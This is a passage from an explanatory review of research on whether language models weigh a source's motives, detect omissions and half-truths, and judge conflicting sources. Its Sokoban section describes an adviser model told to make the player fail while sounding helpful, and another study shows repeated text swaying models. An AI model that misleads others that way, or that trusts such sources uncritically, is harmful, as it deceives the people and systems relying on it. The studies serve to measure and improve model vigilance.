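In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three tests of whether language models allow for a source's motives. In the first, the same model (GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet) played both players in a two-player game. Each player estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contained. The second player had a harder version of the picture and, after making a first guess, saw a number from the first player. The number was either deliberate advice or the first player's real answer, which the second player had "spied".

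Both models moved further towards spied answers than towards advice, as people do. They also moved further when the players shared the reward than when they competed for it. This is a modest achievement, because the prompt told them that advice need not be honest and that spying always revealed the real answer.

When the models reasoned step by step, they moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number in three of four conditions, while people moved about a third of the way. Wu and colleagues suspect that reasoning made the models too trusting. But the models' first guesses were right only 18% to 44% of the time, compared with 55% for people, so the models had more reason to defer to a player with an easier picture.

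The second experiment used the credit-card story and two others, in which a doctor prescribes a drug and an estate agent recommends a house. Each story had four advisers, ranging from a stranger to someone close to the listener, and four possible payments, giving 16 combinations. Ten language models rated how good the offer was, how much the adviser cared about the listener, and how much the payment would matter to the adviser. Wu and colleagues put each language model's ratings of the adviser and the payment into the rational model, then correlated the rational model's predictions with the language model's ratings of the offer. The correlation measures how closely a language model's ratings of the offer follow from its own ratings of the adviser and the payment.

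| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.64 |

Three small models, of three to eight billion parameters, scored between 0.29 and 0.61 against the rational model. The larger non-reasoning models matched people even better than they matched the rational model, which suggests that their answers also reflect some human habits the rational model leaves out.

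The reasoning models did worse, and DeepSeek-R1's average combines two very different results. Its correlation with the rational model was 0.79 when the prompt cast it as the person receiving the advice, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received the advice, which is the more common situation in practice. In that second role, it took no useful account of who was recommending the product or what they earned. Wu and colleagues ran the reasoning models only ten times per condition, against 40 or more for most others, so noise may explain part of the gap. All ten models are well behind the best of December 2026.

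A high correlation in this experiment only means that a model ranks the advisers sensibly. A model that believed all 16 of them far too much could still score 0.9. The task was also easy, because only the adviser and the payment changed between stories and each model rated all 16 speakers in one conversation, which made it fairly obvious what mattered.

The third experiment removed that help. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments at random from YouTube videos, deleted the brand names, and gave the transcripts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. The models rated the product, the channel's trustworthiness and the value of the sponsorship to the channel. The correlations between their ratings and the rational model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19.

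Adding a one-sentence instruction to consider why the channel was recommending the product, and to pay attention to "intentions and incentives", raised all 12 correlations, eight of them significantly in the statistical sense. The highest reached 0.31, still far below the scores for the simple stories. Other prompts, including some based on Grice's ideas, helped less. The correlations also seemed to depend on transcript length. With the motive prompt and no step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's correlation in the first person was 0.39 on the shortest quarter of the transcripts and zero on the longest.

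Wu and colleagues conclude that the extra material in real adverts distracts models from the speaker's motives. *A Cue's Hidden Price*, a 2026 study of shopping agents, identifies some likely distractions. It found that sellers' cues, such as "only a few left in stock", make an agent more likely to choose a product, as a price cut would.

Part of the fall could also come from the sources' motives varying less in the adverts than in the stories. Payments in the stories ranged from nothing to large sums, whereas every YouTube channel in the sample had a sponsor. If motives hardly differ from one advert to the next, they can't explain much of the difference in ratings, and even a sensible reader would rely on what the transcript reveals about the product. Nobody checked whether the products were any good, so the experiment can't show whether the models believed the adverts too much.

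### Bad advice during a task

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Oktar and colleagues, February 2026) measured vigilance by its consequences. Five models played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can get permanently stuck by pushing one into the wrong place. Another model, which always had the correct solution, gave advice. Its instructions were either to help the player or to make the player fail while sounding helpful.

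The five models solved an average of 72% of the puzzles on their own, 88% with helpful advice and 37% with malicious advice. Skill at the game gave little protection against malicious advice. GPT-5 solved every puzzle alone and 88% with malicious advice. Grok 4 Fast solved 98% alone, but its vigilance score implies that it solved only about 24% with malicious advice.

Robinson and colleagues then warned the players that the adviser might be trying to mislead them. With the warning, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been easy to fool, did roughly as well as it had without an adviser. Grok 4 Fast improved but still did far worse than it had alone.

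Models that solved a puzzle despite a malicious adviser used more reasoning than they had needed on their own, while models that failed by following the adviser usually used less. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so its success also counts against the idea that reasoning weakens vigilance.

These advisers gave harmful instructions, which is cruder than misleading with true statements. The players could also see the board and work out where each move would lead. Someone reading a witness statement usually can't check it that way, so the failures are worrying even though the setting is artificial. The advisers had no authority over the players, unlike a manager who pressures a model auditing the company.

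### When nobody states the motive

Readers often have to infer a speaker's motives from source material. Two studies from 2026 compared the motives that people and models inferred from the same story. In it, a physician discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place, and either keeps quiet or reports the colleague to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper.

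Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two groups of 125 and 742 people. The models largely matched people in judging which choices reflected well on the physician, but differed from them in explaining why the physician had acted. On a six-point scale, the models rated the wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did, the wish to harm the colleague 1.07 points lower, and self-interest 0.91 points lower. When the physician reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet, people attributed more hostility to the physician but no more kindness, while every model attributed more kindness.

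Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found the same tendency in newer models: Gemma 4 12B and, in October 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Few other results in this area apply to models close to the current best.

They also asked Gemma to explain in its own words why an insurance employee acted as he did after learning that colleagues had misled customers. Depending on what the employee did, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%.

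Gemma could therefore recognise malice but rarely suggested it unless the text supplied a reason. Wu and Shi looked for hidden suspicion with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity, and found no sign of it. The internal signal for hostile and selfish motives was about as weak as Gemma's ratings of them, and for duty and kindness it was weaker than the ratings. Asking such a model to be franker would probably not produce suspicion, but telling it about a known quarrel or payment might.

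Being more charitable than people is not necessarily a mistake, since the physician is fictional and has no real motive to identify, and people may be too cynical about whistleblowers. Gemma also wasn't charitable to everyone. It rated a physician who kept quiet lower than people did on every motive, including the good ones. The risk is greater when a real motive is missing from the file, as when an employee's complaint doesn't mention that the accused manager recently refused them a promotion. A model that relies on the text to supply a motive will tend to miss it.

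### Which sources models prefer

Models also have to choose between sources that contradict each other. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models pairs of tables about invented people, places and organisations. The tables in each pair differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how far the model's answer shifted.

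The models tended to believe government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Most seldom chose the option to say that the question couldn't be settled, although they had no good evidence either way.

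Repetition overturned this order. When a social media user's table appeared twice, every model came to prefer it to the government's, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. Attributing a single copy to two social media users produced a shift of only about six points, so repeating the text mattered much more than adding a source. A company that makes the same claim in five documents might therefore outweigh a regulator that contradicts it once. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. The models came from older families such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 and had to answer without reasoning first, so newer systems may be less vulnerable.

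Familiar names influence models in a similar way. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) report in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* that 12 models consistently favoured some news outlets, journals and shops over others when choosing between versions of the same content. Some of these preferences were sensible, such as choosing the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers but only 19% for papers on computer vision. Telling the models to disregard the source had little effect.

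The preference can also outweigh the evidence. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested 12 models as search agents that chose items such as products and hotels. The agents chose the item that met fewer of the user's requirements about two-thirds of the time when it came from a favoured source and the better item came from a disfavoured one. Supplying missing information about the items weakened the preference, which suggests that the models had been filling gaps with their impression of the source.

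Reputation is a reasonable guide when nothing else separates two sources, but it doesn't account for motive. A health ministry is usually a better source on disease statistics than an anonymous account, but it has an obvious interest in the answer when the question is whether it ignored a warning. The invented sources in Schuster and colleagues' experiment had no stake in the facts they reported, so the ranking doesn't show whether a model would trust an institution less when that institution is defending itself.

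Some models also make the mistake of treating a speaker's identity as a motive. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements under different attributions. All four agreed less when a statement was attributed to "a person from China". The drop was largest for DeepSeek's reasoning model, at about six percentage points overall and 24 on international politics.

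In one case, this model's agreement with an argument for Taiwan's independence was 85% when the argument was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese author should support the official position. If anything, a vigilant reader would give the Chinese author's argument more weight, because someone who argues against the position others expect of them, perhaps at personal risk, has less to gain from being insincere.

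### When the interested source is right

Dismissing a source just because it has an interest is also a mistake. An innocent company has as much reason to deny wrongdoing as a guilty one, so its denial is weak evidence of innocence and no evidence of guilt. In the simplified case, the adviser on commission considers 1,000 products, half of them good, and recommends about 476 good ones and 366 bad ones. A listener who buys on every recommendation still gains about 1.3 per purchase on average, compared with 4.6 if the adviser had no commission. A listener who ignores the adviser gains nothing. The commission also makes the adviser's silence more informative, since someone with 20 to gain rarely keeps quiet about a good product.

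Studies funded by drug companies tend to report better results for those companies' products, but *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that the researchers need not be dishonest, since a company can fund sincere researchers whose work already suits it. Each paper may then be sound, while the literature as a whole misleads because nobody funded the less convenient studies. A model that treats every company-funded paper as untrustworthy would be unfair to the researchers and would still have no evidence of what the missing studies might have found.

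Sources with no reason to lie can be wrong too. An eyewitness, for example, may identify the wrong person. Oktar and colleagues cite 1984 research in which 75% of defendants were convicted when the main evidence was an eyewitness's word against theirs.

Making a model more suspicious doesn't necessarily make it more discriminating. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested this with statistics instead of motives. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, read a workplace discussion in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. In some versions, one source backed its figure with an impossible statistic, such as a margin of error far too narrow for the number of customers surveyed. When the models reviewed that claim by itself, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the discussion, the impossible statistics increased the source's influence about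 74% as much as valid ones did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the margin of error in 29% of its reasoning but still endorsed the source in about half of those cases.

Pradhan and Goley then told the models to check that each source's numbers were consistent. They measured influence on a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the source with the statistics. For Sonnet 4.5, the instruction reduced the influence of impossible statistics by 0.15 and of valid ones by 0.17, so the model relied less on statistics in general but got no better at telling impossible ones from valid ones. Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces only blanket scepticism. That seems too strong for Opus 4.5, where the influence of impossible statistics fell by 0.24 and that of valid ones by 0.05.

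The same doubt applies to the motive prompt for YouTube adverts. It brought the models' ratings closer to the rational model, but Wu and colleagues did not test whether it also made the models reject good products. Robinson and colleagues' vigilance score is better because it penalises players for failing when given good advice as well as for falling for bad advice. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4 gained little from helpful advisers. Distrust may not be the reason, since the model solved only 28% of the puzzles alone and may have been unable to carry out the advice.

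A fairer test would use claims whose truth the researchers know, made by speakers who have a stake in them but are sometimes right. The researchers would measure a model's hit rate and false alarm rate before and after revealing the speaker's motive. The result might depend on whether the model can look up the claims, because a motive is a good reason to check a claim but matters much less once a reader has checked it.

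## Noticing what a source has left out

A reader who knows a source's motives can often guess what kind of fact the source would want to hide. If the account contains no such fact, the reader has to decide whether the source is hiding one or has none to report. Economists have studied this decision since the early 1980s, and their theory describes how much a reader should infer from a missing fact. The theory assumes that the reader notices the fact is missing, which language models often fail to do.

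### What silence should mean

Suppose a seller knows a product's quality, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The seller can either show a certificate that proves the quality or say nothing, but can't forge one. The buyer pays a price equal to the average quality they expect.

A buyer who read nothing into silence would offer a silent seller 3. A seller with quality 5 would then do better to show the certificate. Once buyers realise this, they know that a silent seller has quality 4 at most, so they lower their offer to 2.5, the average of the remaining levels. The same reasoning then removes the next level, and the next:

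| Quality levels still silent | Offer to a silent seller | Best seller still silent | What that seller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 5 | Discloses |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 | Discloses |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 3 | Discloses |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 | Discloses |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | Gains nothing by disclosing |

In the end only the worst seller has any reason to stay silent, so the buyer is right to assume the worst. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published this result separately in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling. A sceptical reader can therefore bring about full disclosure without any power to compel it. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) explain in *From Design to Disclosure* that concealment is unprofitable because the reader is ready to assume the worst.

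Unravelling requires that sources can prove the truth at no cost, that readers know they can, and that readers adjust their response to every small improvement in the evidence. Real readers often have only a few responses to choose from, such as prosecuting or not prosecuting. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, show how this limit lets sources withhold facts even from a reader who reasons perfectly.

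For example, suppose the price is fixed and the buyer will buy only if the expected quality is at least 4. Sellers with quality 3, 4 and 5 could all show a certificate that reads "at least 3". Their average quality is 4, so the buyer buys from all three. The two better sellers gain nothing by proving more, and the seller with quality 3 sells a product that a fully informed buyer would have refused. A buyer who treated "at least 3" as "exactly 3" would force the better sellers to prove their quality, and full disclosure would return. The outcome therefore depends on how the buyer interprets a true but vague statement.

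### When the source may have nothing to tell

The economist Ronald Dye pointed out a more important exception in 1985. A source may have no evidence, and it usually can't prove that it has none. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, Jiang (2019) reviews several models with this feature and finds that unravelling fails in all of them, because a source with bad news can pass for one with no evidence.

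Suppose a fact is equally likely to be good or bad for the source, who reveals good news and keeps quiet about bad news. Take 1,000 such cases, of which 500 are good and 500 bad. If sources know the fact 70% of the time, 350 of the good cases come out. The other 150 stay hidden because the source doesn't know, along with all 500 bad ones. A reader who meets silence should therefore believe that the fact is bad with probability 500 ÷ 650 = 0.77. If sources know the fact only 20% of the time, 400 good cases stay hidden with the 500 bad ones, and the probability is 500 ÷ 900 = 0.56. In general, where q is the chance that the source knows,

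P(bad | silence) = 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5q)

Silence proves bad news when q is 1, as in Grossman and Milgrom's result, and tells the reader nothing when q is 0. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) cites Rappoport's more general result that readers respond less favourably to a sender they expect to have more information.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) defines a reader's "naive belief" as what they would think if they assumed that the source had disclosed everything. In the example, the naive belief is 0.5 however much the source knows. That is nearly right when the source is poorly informed but badly wrong when it is well informed.

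When Samuel Bronston was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, he answered that his company had had one in Zurich. People who have never had a Swiss account usually know it and can simply say "no", so his failure to do so was strong evidence that he had once had one. The evidence is weaker if he may have misunderstood the question, because he could then have left out a favourable answer innocently. A language model assessing such a transcript needs to judge how likely the speaker was to know the fact, to see that it mattered, and to mention it if it was favourable.

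When a source volunteers a few unfavourable facts, that doesn't prove much either. In Jiang's main example, a hedge fund trades privately for a while before it opens to investors, then publishes its record. The manager can't delete individual bad weeks but can choose when the published record starts, and investors don't know when trading began. However long the record is, a worse period may have come before it. Jiang shows that managers will sometimes publish early losses they could have cut, because a very short record would look suspicious, and that investors who reason correctly will give those losses no weight.

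### Are readers sceptical enough?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed their private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many readers were not sceptical enough about missing information unless they received repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected readers to respond, and these expectations were accurate on average, so withholding was a reasonable strategy against such readers.

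Outside the laboratory, feedback is rare. Someone who reads a witness statement may never learn what the witness left out, and so may never discover that their reading was naive.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether language models draw the right conclusion from silence in a game of this kind. The closest is *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), in which six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, played the court in historical trials from the Old Bailey in London. The models read the evidence in three stages, with either the most or the least incriminating items first. Without special instructions, the larger models' beliefs about guilt correlated moderately with those implied by probability theory, and the order of the evidence had only a limited effect. But the prosecution always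 revealed all its evidence by the end, so the models never had to interpret its silence.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested models that bargained over cheap goods when one side had more information than the other. In all five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the less informed side got the larger share of the gains, the opposite of what game theory predicts. This suggests that models are bad at exploiting private information in a negotiation, but the study did not test how they read an incomplete account.

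Dye's example would make a simple test. Researchers could tell a model that a source knows the relevant fact either 70% or 20% of the time, then ask how likely the fact is to be bad if the source says nothing. A model that ignored the silence would answer 0.5 both times, and one that always treated silence as concealment would answer close to 1. Passing would show only that the model can interpret a silence once someone has pointed it out.

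### Finding a deleted line

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice missing text under about the easiest conditions possible. They gave each model an original document and a copy with roughly a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked it to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed changes to computer code. For the poems, the prompt described the copy as a student's attempt to recite the original from memory.

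Fu and colleagues scored 14 models with F1, which here penalises both overlooked lines and wrongly listed ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6%, both in reasoning mode. GPT-4.1 scored 49.3% and GPT-4o 42.0%. The best models found nearly all the missing numbers, but no model scored above 40% on code. All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier and are far behind the best models of December 2026.

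Document length alone doesn't explain the low scores. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. With deletions, the same models scored between 30% and 74% on poems and between 29% and 36% on code.

Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suspect that a long gap is easier because the model can recite the original until it reaches a line that is still in the copy, whereas scattered gaps keep interrupting the recitation. This is discouraging for detecting strategic omission, since a careful deceiver may need to leave out only one fact.

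Fu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to attention, the mechanism by which these models draw on earlier text. At each step, the model compares what it is processing with a "key" for each piece of earlier text and uses the pieces that match. Unlike an inserted line, a deleted line has no key in the copy for the model to match.

To test this explanation, they marked each gap with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%. These gains fit the attention explanation, but the marker also made the task easier by showing where to look. Even with the gaps marked, Claude scored only 65% on code, so something besides noticing the gap must have gone wrong.

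Even if the attention account is right, these models could still do the task by checking whether each line of the original appears in the copy, since the original still contains the deleted lines. Reasoning models may do something like this. They often wrote several times as much text as the document contained, which Fu and colleagues interpret as attempts to reconstruct the document. But reasoning improved scores by only 7.9% on average in the two models tested with and without it.

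A short conventional program could find every deleted line by comparing the two documents, so an organisation that had both would not need a language model for the task. Fu and colleagues accept that real omissions are harder to detect, because readers seldom have the original and missing evidence isn't the same as a missing string of words. They regard the benchmark as a minimum test that models should pass.

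### Missing facts in clinical notes

In August 2026, Fox, Markham and colleagues tested models on missing facts instead of missing lines in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Many clinics use "AI scribes", programs that turn a recorded consultation into a note for the patient's file. Three earlier audits found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. The usual check is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to evaluate a text and return a verdict or score.

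To measure what judges miss, Fox and colleagues needed notes they knew were complete. They could not use clinicians' notes as the reference, because an audit of 98 found that every one differed from its transcript in some way that mattered. They therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript, then repaired the notes to match. From the repaired notes they made 500 pairs, each with a complete note and a copy containing one error. The error was an omitted fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202.

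This task differs from detecting when a witness misleads an investigator. The study concerns AI-written notes, models helped produce the notes in the test, and nobody left anything out in order to deceive. The judge could also read the full transcript, which contained every missing fact, while an investigator often has only the witness's statement.

The researchers tested eight versions of the judge, all using the same OpenAI GPT model with reasoning switched off and a short limit on its answers. They first measured how often each judge scored the flawed note below the complete version, counting ties as half, so that guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Even the best version did little better than guessing when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

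In practice, a judge has only one note and no complete version to compare it with. None of the eight was usable under those conditions. The one that had done best on pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones. Two others flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions, but also about 32% of the complete ones.

A model from Google's Gemini family showed the same gap between omissions and other errors, though one version could flag about a fifth of the incomplete notes with a false alarm rate below 4%. That model could not run with reasoning off, so the improvement may come from reasoning, the model itself, or both.

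People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and they caught omissions about as often as false statements. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Fox and colleagues tried five ways to improve the GPT judge. They told it to check for completeness as well as accuracy, asked for a score instead of a yes or no, asked eight times and combined the answers, reworded the instructions, and let a program search for a better prompt. Most of these changes affected how often the judge flagged notes but did little to help it tell incomplete notes from complete ones.

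Telling the judge to look for omissions made it flag more texts, whether or not they were flawed. The effect is clear in a separate set of clinical texts whose errors were all false statements, not omissions. With the added instruction, the judge flagged 97% of the flawed texts, up from 88%, and 73% of the correct ones, up from 53%.

The developers' own judge originally had an instruction that omissions were not errors. Deleting this line did not improve detection of incomplete notes, but replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16% to 26%, with false alarms unchanged at 12%.

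### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues suspected that asking a model "is anything missing?" gives it nothing to check. They had more success when they divided the question into steps. One call to a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, a second removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance, and a third decides whether each fact, such as the patient's allergy to clindamycin, appears in the note.

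The prompt-writing program had independently arrived at the same procedure. Its best prompt from an early search had the judge list the facts and check them one by one, but the judge did poorly because the researchers had switched off its reasoning. When the judge was allowed to reason, the same prompt caught more omissions than any other method with a false alarm rate low enough for practical use.

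The next table compares the methods on single notes. The last column applies the base-rate formula used earlier for lie detection, assuming that one note in 20 has an omission.

| Method | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, scored, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% | 6% |
| One question, yes or no, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | 6% |
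| List then check, in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 32% |
| List then check, in one prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 24% |

Both list-and-check methods are a large improvement, but they still miss most omissions. They also fail when the note still mentions the missing fact in passing elsewhere, as when a doctor's conclusion refers to a finding that is no longer in the examination section. Because the steps are separate, each flag identifies a missing fact, so a person can check it quickly.

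The step-by-step method may have succeeded because it resembled the test, which the researchers also built by listing facts from transcripts. Fox and colleagues reply that a simpler fact-checking recipe, with different prompts and a different model to extract the facts, distinguished the paired notes about as well. They also gave a physician ten notes on which the step-by-step method and the best single-question judge disagreed, without revealing which had given which verdict. The physician agreed with the step-by-step method on all ten. This is useful evidence, but the sample is small and the physician was one of the paper's authors.

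The simpler recipe flagged 98.7% of the complete notes because it listed about 62 facts per consultation, including many that no real note would contain, and treated any missing fact as an error. A useful list should include only facts that an honest writer would include, which is again Grice's maxim of Quantity.

Models don't naturally agree on which facts matter. When two leading models graded the importance of facts, their agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In another run, a different pair of models using a written rubric reached 0.66. An investigator who asked several models to report only "important" omissions would probably get different answers unless the request explained what counted as important.

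The harder problem for an investigator is getting a list of facts to look for. Without a transcript, a model can't extract the facts that a witness failed to mention, but it could start from what a full account should contain. For a road accident, the list might include the speed of each car, the state of the traffic lights, and whether either driver was using a phone. For a company report, it might include every item the law requires. The model could then mark each item as stated, denied or missing. It might also look for the missing facts elsewhere, as models do when they check misleading claims against retrieved evidence.

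A general list would flag many innocent gaps, because witnesses don't see everything. By Dye's reasoning, a driver who never mentions the traffic lights had every chance to see them, so the omission deserves a follow-up question, whereas a passenger asleep in the back seat probably has nothing to add. No study has yet tested whether a model using such a list can tell these cases apart.

### When the official record has a gap

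Records that could reveal an omission can also be incomplete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested in November 2026 what happens when an LLM judge reads an incomplete record alongside the evidence. They used RFCs, the internet's technical standards, which newer documents often replace. The publisher keeps an official index of replacements, so the researchers knew the right answers.

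Each question asked which document specified some technology on a certain date. The proposed answer sometimes cited a document that a newer one had already replaced, and the judge had to detect this. Shah and colleagues always gave the judge the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but removed any sentence that announced the replacement. In some versions, they also gave it a line from the index about the cited document.

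With a correct index, the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half the entries, so that the index wrongly listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts alone | Index says "in force" | Index says "no replacement recorded" | Index labelled as an unverified note | Index with a warning that it is incomplete |
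|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete index than with no index. The same thing happened when the researchers deleted a different random selection of entries, though half the affected documents were the same. The sample is too small to rank the judges reliably.

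The third column of results is the most relevant to half-truths. Unlike "in force", which is false, "no replacement recorded" is true and misleads only because the index has lost the entry. The judges still missed many replacements that they had caught from the texts.

The judges gave too little weight to the texts once the index seemed to settle the matter. Some trust in the index was reasonable, since they had no reason at first to think it incomplete. But if half the cited documents had been replaced and the index listed half of those replacements, the absence of an entry should lower the probability that a document was replaced only from 50% to 33%, which good evidence in the texts should easily outweigh.

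In most of the missed cases, the judges reported no problem at all. This may be partly because the original form gave them no way to report a conflict between the index and the texts. When Shah and colleagues added that option, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 documents, so it had often detected the conflict without reporting it. GPT-5.5 used the option twice, Gemma three times and Claude never.

When warned that the index was incomplete, every judge except Gemma recovered most of the catches it had lost, but the warning also brought back their mistakes. The test included 48 correct answers that cited an older document which a newer one had amended but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly called 8 of these documents replaced when it had only the texts, none when it also had the incomplete index, and 8 again when it was given the warning. The index was right about all 48, so a judge that weighed it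 against the texts should still have avoided most of these mistakes. Shah and colleagues conclude that the judges seemed to have gone back to relying on the texts alone.

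## Checking half-truths against outside evidence

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debating the Unspoken* that a politician can truthfully say the national debt fell by 15% and still mislead people if the debt had risen by 20% earlier in the same term. A debt of 100 would have risen to 120 and then fallen to 102, slightly higher than when the term began.

Most automated fact-checkers look for relevant evidence, then label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They would label this one as supported, because official figures confirm the 15% fall and nothing contradicts it. To catch the half-truth, a checker has to work out what the claim leads people to believe, here that the politician reduced the debt overall, and test that conclusion against facts the claim omits. Outside evidence can make this easier because it states the missing fact, and models have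 trouble noticing when something has been left out of a text.

### Testing the implied conclusion

*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) describes TRACER, a system that adds this test to an existing fact-checking program. One example is the claim "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." HiSS, a program that splits a claim into parts and checks each one, labelled it true because utility costs did rise during Obama's presidency. TRACER then reviewed that verdict in three stages.

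In the first stage, a small language model compares each sentence of evidence with the claim and labels it "presented" if the claim already conveys it, or "hidden" if it doesn't. The rise in bills is presented, while the fact that electricity rates had risen faster under President Bush is hidden.

In the second stage, a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned for this task writes the conclusion the claim suggests. Here it inferred that Obama's economic policies were to blame for the higher bills.

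The third stage looks for hidden evidence that would change this conclusion. A model writes up to three yes-or-no questions that bear on the conclusion and turns them into assumptions. For the utility claim, a suitable assumption would be that bills rose unusually fast under Obama. The model then imagines that the assumption is false and decides whether the conclusion becomes less likely. In symbols, TRACER keeps an assumption A if

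P(Z | do(not A)) < P(Z)

where Z is the conclusion and "do" means setting A to false while leaving everything else alone. The notation suggests a calculation, but the model only chooses between "no change", "more likely" and "less likely", so the result is still its opinion.

TRACER then searches the hidden evidence for sentences that support or contradict the remaining assumptions. If it finds none, it keeps the original verdict. For the utility claim, it found the comparison with Bush and changed the verdict to half-true.

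### Scores on 15,000 political claims

To test TRACER, Tang and colleagues built PolitiFact-Hidden, a dataset of 14,994 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. PolitiFact's ratings take completeness into account, as the definitions reproduced in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) make clear. The dataset merges the six ratings into three labels:

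| PolitiFact rating | Meaning | Label in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing important missing | True |
| Mostly true | Accurate, but needs clarifying or adding to | Half-true |
| Half true | Partly accurate, but omits important details or context | Half-true |
| Mostly false | Has some truth, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression | False |
| False | Inaccurate | False |
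| Pants on fire | Inaccurate and ridiculous | False |

The test set contains 93 true claims, 406 half-true ones and 1,501 false ones, so a program that always answered "false" would be 75% accurate. GPT-4o-mini, reasoning step by step, scored 76.3% without TRACER and 78.5% with it. Adding TRACER to HiSS, which ran on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, raised its accuracy from 78.3% to 81.9%. Four other fact-checking programs scored between 48.8% and 70.0%.

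Results for the half-true label are more informative. The rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall. d′ is the discrimination index used for lie detection.

| Method | Half-truths labelled half-true | Other claims labelled half-true | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | 64% | 20% | 1.2 |
| The same with TRACER | 79% | 21% | 1.6 |
| HiSS | 38% | 8% | 1.1 |
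| The same with TRACER | 67% | 14% | 1.5 |

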